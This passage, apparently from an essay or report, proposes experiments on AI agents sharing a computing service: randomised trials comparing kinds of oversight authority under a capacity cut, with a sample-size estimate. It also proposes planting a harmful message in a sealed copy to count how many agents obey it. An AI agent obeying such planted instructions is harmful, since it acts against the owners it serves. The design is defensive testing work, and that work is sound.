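A more direct test would randomly assign identical groups of agents to one authority, several coordinated authorities, several uncoordinated ones, or a central limit with local rules. Each regime would have the same budget and information. Researchers would then cut the price service's capacity in half on a set date and record how many requests it answered, how long recovery took, which owners lost out and how much computing the coordination used. *Draining the Energy Commons* provides a useful benchmark by calculating how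 a single planner acting for the whole group would have used the same reserve. If the true recovery rates were 50% under one regime and 70% under another, researchers would need about 90 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is easy with simulated agents but practically impossible with aquifers.

A second trial would plant the harmful message in a sealed copy of the system. It would measure how many agents obeyed, how soon someone stopped it and how often the safeguards blocked honest payments. It should vary whether the authorities use the same model to look for fraud. Reid and colleagues call for shared test environments where organizations can enter their own agents, since no company can accurately simulate a competitor's. Companies could run the first trial on a real service, where a mistake would usually mean a late order, but the second should use play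 money.
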